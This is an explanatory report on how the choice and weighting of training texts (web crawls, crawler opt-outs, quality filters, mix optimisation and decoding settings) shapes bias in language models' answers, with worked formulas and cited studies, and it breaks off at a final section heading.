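# How the mix of training texts biases language models, and whether to oversee the inputs or trace the outputs

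## What is a training mix, and what counts as bias?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and its developer chooses which writing to include and in what proportions. These choices affect which opinions the model's answers favour, how they portray groups of people, and how well the model works in different languages. Someone who wants to limit the resulting biases can inspect the writing, try to trace an answer back to the texts that influenced it, or test only the answers.

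### From text to assistant

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token and a rare one several. Developers count in tokens when they describe the size of a corpus, the large collection of texts they assemble for training. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did follow in the text, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that this token becomes slightly more probable. For a corpus of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ and parameters $\theta$, training drives down the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the text surprises the model on average:

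$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, stresses that this measure covers only how closely the model approximates the distribution of human writing. It does not account for whether a sentence is true or fair to the people it describes.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this exercise over trillions of tokens. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented each stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and published the training data. Their pretraining corpus held 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question-answering, and one of 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. These three stages used more than 90% of the project's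 computing power and produced a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with supervised training, in which the model still predicts tokens, but in dialogues that show the kind of answer the developer wants. Preference training comes next. In the version Resnik describes, the model generates answers, people rate or rank them, and the developer uses the ratings to build an automatic scorer that predicts which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before. Without that penalty, the model can end up producing gibberish that happens to score well. Olmo 3 went through a further round of reinforcement learning,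 partly on problems whose answers a program can check.

### The mix is a recipe

The training mix is the set of texts a developer trains a model on, together with the share each kind of text has. The shares matter because developers rarely use text in the proportions in which they find it. Ettinger and colleagues first collected a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and then drew the pretraining mix from it:

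| Kind of text | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

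Code made up about 1.5% of the pool but almost 7% of the mix, because the developers repeated it roughly three times and left out nearly half of the web text. Two developers could start from the same pool and end up with quite different mixes, so an inspector can learn less from a list of sources alone than it might seem.

The training mix also includes post-training data. These texts are a small amount compared with the pretraining corpus, but somebody selected them too, and the model trains on them last. The stages are also not clearly separated. For example, the Olmo 3 developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage that precedes post-training. If the definition covered only "pretraining data", a developer could avoid scrutiny of material by adding it a stage later.

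### Texts learned and texts looked up

A chatbot can also draw on documents that were never in its training mix. When it searches the web or receives an uploaded file, software gives the model the retrieved text along with the user's question, and the model's parameters don't change. In Online Journalism Blog's *Why I'm no longer saying AI is "biased"*, Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism, notes that the chatbot Claude still described Pope Francis as the reigning pope after his death in 2025, because its training data ended in October 2024. A web search would have supplied the news.

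Retrieval can supply a model with news, but it can also bias its answers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million articles by state media, meaning outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. The articles came from corpora that developers use for pretraining, so they can reach a model through its training mix. In a separate experiment, the researchers left training unchanged and supplied such articles with the questions. Four models, none newer than 2024, answered 720 queries about which country a disputed territory belongs to. Retrieving one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their measure of factuality, fell in 8 of 16 state media set-ups and rose in 2. When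 the models retrieved from Wikipedia itself, agreement rose in 7 of 8 set-ups.

Bias that comes from material a chatbot looks up would remain even if the training mix were perfectly cleaned up, and searching the training texts would not reveal its cause. Anyone who finds a slanted answer therefore has to check first whether the chatbot was looking things up.

### Bias against what?

In ordinary speech, bias is a fault. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, uses the word this way for outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" across groups. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, prefer an older, more neutral meaning, deviation from a standard. In their example, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both shares differ from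 women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on what the share should be, which can't be determined from employment statistics.

The neutral sense is more useful for comparing remedies because anyone who alleges a bias must name the standard. In this sense, a language model is biased if its outputs differ systematically from a stated standard. If $s$ is a score for an answer (say, 1 if it supports a policy and 0 if it does not) and $s^*$ is the value the standard prescribes, the bias is the average score over many answers minus that value: $b = \mathbb{E}[s] - s^*$.

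The choice of $s^*$ can change whether a chatbot counts as biased, and in which direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot asked whether the government should tax carbon emissions argues for the tax in 70% of its answers, while half the population and 90% of economists favour it. The chatbot then leans 20 points towards the tax relative to the population's opinions, and 20 points away from it relative to expert opinion. A tester who cares about equal treatment of groups would instead present the user as a conservative in half the trials and as a progressive in the rest, and compare the answers. If the chatbot argues for the tax 70% of the time with both, the tester finds no bias.

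"Equal treatment" can mean equal outcomes across groups or equal error rates across groups. The British government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) distinguishes the two and warns that such measures often conflict.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) doubt that matching public opinion amounts to political neutrality, and propose another standard. Their standard rules out any answer if another gets more approval from one side of an issue and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, and on every issue at least one answer won high approval from both sides, so chatbots, at least, can meet this standard. They chose policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions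 of fact, such as whether the climate is changing, because any definition of neutrality has to deal with differences in values that nobody can resolve.

Other papers measure bias against other standards. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report news, uses editorial rules written by experts, but does not present them as the only or best definition of neutrality. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares one model with a set of others. This is useful where nobody can agree on a correct answer, but if all the models lean the same way, perhaps because their developers drew on the same web pages, the method cannot detect the shared bias.

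*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Ghosh and Wilson of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the word. Murray-Rust and colleagues conclude that bias is the wrong concept for general conversation with a chatbot, where no law or benchmark supplies a standard. They would rather ask what position a model's answers reflect and who put it there. This is a good objection to calling a model biased without saying what it is being compared with. The objection is weaker once a tester has stated the comparison, and a regulator who wants to know whether a remedy worked will need some comparison anyway.

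Bias also differs from plain error. A chatbot that dates a treaty sometimes too early and sometimes too late is unreliable but not biased, because its mistakes have no consistent direction. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a proposal for reducing bias in models' answers, likewise counts a deviation as bias only if it is structured and repeatable. Mistakes can be biased if they keep favouring the same party, but bias can also exist without any mistake. Resnik points out that nurses are statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Someone at a party who therefore assumes that the woman in the dress is more likely than the man in the suit to be a nurse has the statistics right, but has still treated her in a way many people would object to. Correcting false statements in a corpus would not reduce this sort of bias.

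### Three ways to deal with a lean

Suppose that a chatbot praises a government more when people ask about it in one language than when they ask in another, a pattern that Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found in commercial models. The standard here is equal treatment: the same question should get an equally favourable answer in both languages. (This does not settle which of the two answers is the better one.)

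Input oversight means documenting, inspecting or regulating the training mix, including post-training data. In this case, an inspector would work out what share of the text in each language comes from government-controlled media, and a regulator could make the developer publish that share or change it.

Attribution means estimating which training texts caused a given output. For example, an investigator would take one flattering answer and estimate which of the millions or billions of documents in the corpus did most to make it likely.

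Output testing means measuring the bias in a model's answers without looking at its training data. A tester would ask the model the same questions many times in both languages and have raters score how favourable the answers are.

This report examines the claim that overseeing what goes into training is more effective against bias than tracing each answer back to its sources. The claim has an empirical part, that the training mix shapes the bias in a model's outputs, and a governance part, that oversight should therefore begin with the inputs. The second part depends on the first, since there would be little point in overseeing a mix that made no difference. Danks and London give one reason to move from the first to the second: people who see only a finished model and its behaviour may never find out that its training data were biased. But a regulator could accept that the mix shapes the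 bias and still begin elsewhere, for example because outsiders cannot access the corpus, or because a bilingual questionnaire would reveal the bias sooner than counting articles would.

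## Who and what decides which texts a model learns from?

Publishers decide which crawlers may take their pages, engineers write rules for discarding pages, and small programs score the billions of documents that remain. Nobody reads the whole corpus before a model learns from it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret. Olmo 3 and its public corpus, Dolma 3, therefore give the clearest view of these decisions, although commercial developers may filter and weight their text differently.

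### Collecting the web

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies that has been growing since 2008. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, report that Common Crawl text makes up over 80% of the training corpora for GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama models. The archive's operators do not try to select pages for quality, but they save only a fraction of the web. Pages their crawler misses are therefore also missing from the text that developers take from the archive.

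Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents, many of them copies of the same pages. They also ran their own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, so the corpus probably lacks much of the research that journals sell.

### Websites that opt out

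A website owner can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may take. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that site owners could use this file to block GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data. Owners can block crawlers from Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl in the same way.

In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, according to Google Chrome usage data. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

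Of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political lean and factual reliability, 34.2% disallowed GPTBot. The share was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. It was 58.0% among politically neutral outlets, 19.6% among left-leaning ones and 4.1% among right-leaning ones.

Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, found a similar gap among 9,611 news and media publishers. Of the highly factual ones, 47% restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of the least factual. The highly factual publishers were also 18 percentage points more likely to restrict training crawlers than search crawlers run by the same companies, perhaps because search can send readers back to the publisher. Among the least factual, the difference was 4 points. A newspaper can thus be absent from a model's training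 data and still appear in its answers when the chatbot searches the web.

Site size may explain part of the political gap, since popular sites block more often. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. The Daily Mail and the Telegraph, both right-leaning, blocked every AI crawler checked, as did the BBC and the New York Times. Fox News and GB News allowed them all, but so did the Independent and Politico. The 4.1% figure probably describes small right-leaning sites better than large right-leaning newspapers.

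A robots.txt file is only a request, and it does not prove what a developer used. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the files. But a company can ignore the request or buy the text from a third party that scraped it. An industry body also told publishers in January 2026 that many of their files contained typing errors or faulty settings.

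When a website blocks a crawler, the copies already made are not removed. Over 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl, comes from pages that Common Crawl is no longer allowed to copy.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked the others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. By January 2026 both papers were on Tobitt's list of sites that blocked them all. A publisher that licenses its text to OpenAI can supply its archive directly, so you can't tell from its robots.txt file whether OpenAI has the text.

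The effect of this blocking on the mix of training texts is less certain than the blocking itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified websites by whether mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared their links on Twitter. In FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They do not claim that blocking caused the rise, and the size of the rise is also doubtful because they give larger figures for similar changes elsewhere in the paper. They looked for a decline in educational quality but found a small improvement. Still, a gap this wide between reliable and unreliable outlets gives developers a reason to check how much of their corpora now comes from each.

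### From 253 billion documents to 3 billion

Once the pages are in hand, the decisions pass to the developer. This is what happened to the web documents in Dolma 3:

| Step | What decides | What goes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl releases | The archive's crawler and site owners | Pages it never visited or could not take | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Fixed thresholds and a language classifier | Very short or repetitive pages, spam, other languages | 38.7 billion |
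| Exact duplicates | A comparison of whole texts | All copies but one | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | A similarity threshold of about 80% | All versions but the most recent | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | A minimum length of 500 bytes | Menus, footers and other recurring text | 9.7 billion |
| Final sampling | Quality scores and topic weights | Low-scoring pages and much of some topics | 3.15 billion |

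The rules in the second row are crude. Length limits alone removed 103.4 billion documents, and symbol limits removed another 56.5 billion. Ettinger and colleagues took most of these rules from DCLM, an earlier open corpus, so an engineer's guess about the minimum length of a document can pass from one corpus to the next.

The language filter kept only documents that a classifier recognised as English. It removed 6.2 billion documents, about 12% of those that had passed the earlier filters. That share is surprisingly small, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only half of the top million websites are mainly in English and that Common Crawl has a broadly similar mix of languages. The rules on length and symbols had probably already removed many pages in other languages. The developers also kept only English PDFs. If Olmo 3 works badly in Swahili, this filtering is the likely reason,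 and it can be identified without a sophisticated method.

Removing duplicates keeps a model from training on the same footer millions of times, but it also erases information about how widely a text circulated. A news agency report reprinted by five hundred papers and a post on one person's blog can each end up as a single document. Ettinger and colleagues knew they were losing information about quality, since earlier research had found that text with more copies tends to be slightly better. They removed the copies anyway so that they could later repeat the pages that their own quality score ranked highest.

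### Which writing scores as good

The quality score comes from a classifier, a small program that learns to tell two sets of examples apart. Ettinger and colleagues used conversations with chatbots, instructions with model answers, and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum as examples of good text. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles a helpful answer to a question, whether or not the answer is true. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each.

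Researchers have worried for some years about whose writing such scores exclude. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained it with Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

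Each of these effects was small. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. School and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The subject of an article mattered far more: opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. In a separate test, the filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. The filter's "quality" score therefore measured something like resemblance to published prose on public affairs, which is a defensible criterion but a poor guide to accuracy.

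A later study, *AboutMe* (2024), examined ten quality and English-language filters using website creators' descriptions of themselves. Removal rates differed by topic and by region of the world, according to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of filters for image data.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. A classifier that estimates whether a text is in this variety flagged 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The roughly thirtyfold difference between the last two is more informative, because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a program scored as educational.

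The researchers then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language.

The filters probably do disadvantage the dialect, but this experiment cannot show by how much. To test the filters, Deas and colleagues chose documents whose dialect the classifier had identified with at least 80% confidence. When native speakers checked a sample from another web corpus, C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the documents with such high scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. The documents in white mainstream English were also about 50% longer on average, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that the GPT-3 filter gave longer texts higher scores.

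The same study also examined a cruder filter. The makers of C4 discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the classifier flagged as African American Language. Some of the loss was intended. The native speakers judged more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the version of C4 without the word list, so simply restoring the missing pages would be a bad remedy. The speakers also thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some of these texts came from companies' marketing accounts.

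### Choosing the weights

After filtering, the developer must decide how much of each kind of text to use. A full training run costs millions of dollars, so rather than guess, developers test different mixes on small models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for Olmo 3.

The developers train a large number of trial models, each with 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. Every trial model gets a different random mix. The developers then test all of them on about 50 tasks in mathematics, programming and question-answering, and measure how badly the correct answer surprises each model, in bits per byte of text. Lower is better. From these results they fit a formula for each task that predicts the score of any mix, including mixes that they never tried. Finally, a program searches for the mix with the best predicted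 average:

$$\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(c_i+\exp\Big(\sum_{j}A_{ij}\,p_j\Big)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_j\le\frac{kN_j}{R}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of text of kind $j$, and $A_{ij}$ measures how much that kind raises or lowers the error on task $i$. The constant $c_i$ is the error that no mix removes. The condition on the right lets text of kind $j$ appear at most $k$ times on average, where $N_j$ is the number of tokens of that kind and $R$ is the total number of tokens the model trains on.

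In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, $R$ was a trillion tokens and $k$ was 4. Mathematical web pages made up 0.5% of the pool, or 34 billion tokens, so they could fill at most 4 × 34 / 1,000, or 13.6%, of the mix. The search set their share at this limit, and might have set it higher if allowed.

Politics, the largest of the 24 topics in the web pages, lost share instead. Political web pages and PDFs together made up 10.4% of the pool, but only 3.6% of the mix when Chen and colleagues recalculated it in full, and 5.0% when they used a method that saves computation by reusing earlier results. The second method achieved 98% of the first's improvement in test scores, yet its mix contained about twenty times as many political PDFs and only a third as many political web pages. Both mixes were experimental, not the final Olmo 3 weights, and the share of political text doesn't show which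 side it favours. But they show that two mixes can lead to almost equal performance on the chosen tasks while differing greatly in political content. None of those tasks measures political lean or the treatment of social groups, so the calculation gives no preference to the less biased mix.

Another method, DoReMi (2023), adjusts the mix's weights while it trains one or two small models. The later RegMix uses 512 tiny models with a million parameters each. Chen and colleagues found that models this small are an unreliable guide to which mix will suit a larger model, while models of 15 million parameters or more do much better. Some methods aim for good predictions on text held back from training instead of high benchmark scores, but that target is no closer to a measure of bias.

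People still make the important choices, because they pick the tasks. When Ettinger and colleagues optimised for question-answering, mathematics or programming alone, they got three different mixes, each best at its own target. In principle, a developer could add a test of political balance or of performance in dialects. One practical obstacle is that a trial model with 30 million parameters can barely answer a question, let alone show a consistent political leaning.

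### Repeating and rewriting

Within each topic, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the pages with the highest quality scores. The top 5% could appear up to seven times, lower-scoring pages appeared less often, and the bottom 40% were left out. In tests on models with a billion parameters, this worked better than any simple cut-off they tried. It also magnifies any bias in the classifier that scores the pages, because a page that scores slightly better than its neighbour may appear several more times, whereas a simple cut-off would usually treat the two the same.

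The last source of text is other language models. About 58% of the Olmo 3 mix for the 100-billion-token stage after pretraining was synthetic, meaning that a model had written or rewritten it. Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite mathematical web pages. They did this partly because similar existing collections had been made with Llama, whose licence would have required any model trained on them to have "Llama" in its name.

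Synthetic text can be clearer and better suited to a task than anything on the web, but it loses the original author's wording and sometimes the context. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that biases can also pass from the model that writes such text to the model that learns from it. The risk seems slight for a worked algebra problem and greater for questions about society. For example, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turned discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which contributed 5.9 billion tokens to the mix. Anyone can download and read those questions, but OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o mini learned from, so readers cannot trace all the influences on even a fully open corpus.

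## How does the mix of texts turn into a bias in the answers?

A model learns only to predict the next token. This is enough to make its answers reflect the proportions of its corpus, even though it keeps no copy of the corpus to look up opinions in.

### Why a model copies proportions

Suppose that the words "The carbon tax is a" appear 100 times in a corpus, and that an approving word follows 65 times and a disapproving word 35 times. If the model gives approval the probability $p$, its average loss on these passages is

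$$-0.65\log p-0.35\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.65$, where it equals 0.647 (using natural logarithms). It rises to 0.693 if the model treats the two as equally likely and to 0.874 if it gives approval 90%. The same holds for any set of possible next tokens. If $q(y)$ is how often $y$ follows in the corpus, the loss has two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The training loss is the sum of the entropy of the text and the relative entropy, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies and is zero only when they match. Training doesn't change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the loss only by making the model imitate the corpus more closely.

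Learning a harmful regularity lowers the loss just as learning a harmless one does. In an example from Resnik, "nurse" appears near "hospital" more often than near "theatre" because of what nurses do, and near "she" more often than near "he" because most nurses are currently women.

Errors can get into a model in the same way. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured how the models divided their probability between the correct solution and the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors all followed one false rule, it got about 49%, almost exactly its share of the corpus. With another false rule it got 56%, so a consistent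 error does not always become as probable as the correct solution. Still, training may do little to keep a model from learning a false claim that many texts repeat in the same form.

### A corpus as a mixture of sources

The proportions that matter are those among the texts that resemble the prompt. A simplified formula treats the corpus as a mixture of sources:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x),\qquad w_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,p_j(x)}$$

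Here $p_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a text from source $k$ continues with $y$ after the prompt $x$. The weight $w_k(x)$ is the probability that a text beginning with $x$ comes from source $k$. It depends on the source's share of the corpus, $\pi_k$, and on how typical the prompt is of that source. A source can be a newspaper, a genre, or a group of writers with similar opinions.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In the theory, every document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a Wikipedia biography, and the model infers the concept from the prompt. The paper assumes that the model fits its corpus perfectly, and tests the theory only on small artificial corpora.

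Suppose that source A supplies 90% of the text relevant to a question about some policy, and approves of the policy 70% of the time. Source B supplies the other 10% and approves 20% of the time. The model then approves with probability

$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.2=0.65$$

If you ask the model about the policy many times, it will usually answer as A would and occasionally as B would, rather than expressing moderate support each time.

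If a user instead asks the question in a language in which B supplies 80% of the relevant text, the probability of approval becomes $0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.2=0.30$. The most likely answer changes from approval to disapproval, although the corpus and the parameters are the same. The ratio of B's weight to A's must be 36 times as high under the second prompt as under the first. A change of language can easily produce a shift this large, because many outlets publish in only one language.

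### Does the language of the prompt select the sources?

In practice, the mix of texts only partly carries over into the answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave their most left-wing and libertarian answers in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model. Differences in the training texts could explain this, but so could differences in how the translated questions were worded.

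Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much less variation. They put 239 statements from European voting advice websites to 15 models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and analysed the six models whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. The models' overall political lean did not differ significantly between English and the other languages, but their answers differed on a few issues, such as environmental protection, which they supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian.

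The researchers then trained two of the models towards left-wing or right-wing views, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages. If the models had kept a separate set of sources for each language, the English manifestos should have changed only the English answers. What a model learns in one language evidently spreads to others, which weakens the selection the formula predicts. The formula would still predict larger gaps between languages whose media differ more, such as Chinese and English.

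### Texts that are missing

A text can also bias a model by being absent. If source $j$ disappears from the corpus and the others keep their relative sizes, the probability of an answer changes by

$$\Delta p=\frac{w_j}{1-w_j}\,(p-p_j)$$

where $p$ is the probability before the removal and $p_j$ is the probability that source $j$ alone would give. Without B, approval rises from 0.65 to 0.70 in the first language, but from 0.30 to 0.70 in the second. The same deletion can thus go almost unnoticed by one group of users and reverse the answers another group gets. (For one text among billions, $w_j$ is usually so small that the formula gives almost no change.)

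Suppose a third group of outlets, C, has written as much about the policy as A and approves only 20% of the time, but blocks AI crawlers. With C in the corpus, the model would approve in the first language with probability $(0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.2)/1.9$, or about 0.44, instead of 0.65. An inspector could read every document in the corpus without C and find nothing objectionable, because the bias comes from the documents missing from it. This is why the gap in blocking between reliable and unreliable news outlets matters, although nobody has yet shown how much it changes the answers.

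A model can also learn almost nothing from some of the text in its training corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped. With a 20% share, a smaller model still failed after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

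Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by learning common patterns of web text, and individual biographies become worth storing only when they appear often enough. The required frequency falls as models grow, and it is probably far lower for an opinion than for the birthplaces of 320,000 people, because an opinion takes little capacity to store. The result is therefore a better guide to which obscure people and places a model knows about than to its politics. One remedy may be to include fewer biographies and repeat each one more often, which helped the models memorise more of them in total.

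### Other ways in which real models depart from the formula

A source's influence depends on more than its size. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that when training texts made conflicting claims, a Llama 2 model tended to favor the claims in more formal text. Text from a government gazette may therefore influence a model's answers more than the same number of tokens from a forum.

Models also learn rare text less accurately than common text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained models on an artificial language for which they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. The models underestimated the probability of new sentences, especially rare ones. More training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The lost probability went partly to malformed sentences, and not to the most common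 ones. The models were the size of GPT-2, and later models are much better at rare text, but the experiment shows that a minority's way of writing can lose probability without the majority's gaining any.

The formula also assumes that the model updates its weights consistently as it reads. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), earlier researchers derived a condition that any predictor that does this must meet, and found that language models violate it.

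Finally, a model can learn associations that no text in its corpus contains. In Resnik's example, writers rarely mention *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae together, but a model can connect them because both often appear near the word "outnumbered". Prejudices can spread through the same kind of indirect association. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites an experiment in which models choosing between candidates developed preferences among social groups that the researchers had made up. The corpus could not have contained opinions about those groups, so searching it for passages hostile to them would have found nothing.

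### How decoding exaggerates a majority

A model outputs probabilities, and software then chooses a token, a step called decoding. One method is to draw at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so the odds of approval in the example go from 1.86 to 3.45, and its probability from 0.65 to about 0.78. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

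| Decoding | Approval in the first language | Approval in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 1 | 0 |

A gap of 35 points between the languages has become one of 100, and the training texts had no part in the increase.

The example treats an opinion as a single choice, but a real answer contains hundreds of tokens, and its stance may depend on several of them. This may be one reason experiments have produced different results on how much temperature matters. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's rate of biased code fell from about 0.51 at temperature 0 to about 0.43 at temperature 1, while Qwen3-8B's rate barely changed. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also found significant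 effects, but the settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text about people. But *Computer says 'no'* (2023) found no significant effect of temperature on ChatGPT's ethnic bias, and *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested stereotypes from Nepal, found only minor changes.

Averages can also hide the effect. Exaggerating the majority in each occupation would push some occupations towards all women and others towards all men, and these changes would partly cancel out in the total. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Always taking the likeliest token raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%.

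Another explanation is that the model's answers may already be so one-sided that temperature can barely exaggerate them further. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 trials, though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution. On some of their tasks, the model favoured one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. Base models came closer to the requested proportions but weren't reliable either. This collapse onto one answer is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the population they are supposed to match.

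Che and colleagues found a much larger decoding effect in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One of these models, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that a story's manager was a woman, but with its default settings only 21% of the managers in its stories were women. The software first fills the blanks where the model's predictions are most probable, and these early words tended to suggest a man before any pronoun appeared. It also tends to reject the less probable pronoun when the model generates it. Filling four blanks at a time instead of one, which is faster, raised the share of men from 55% to 80% in stories where the model did not clearly favor either gender. Inspecting the corpus or the parameters would not have revealed this bias.

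### Do models amplify the bias in their texts?

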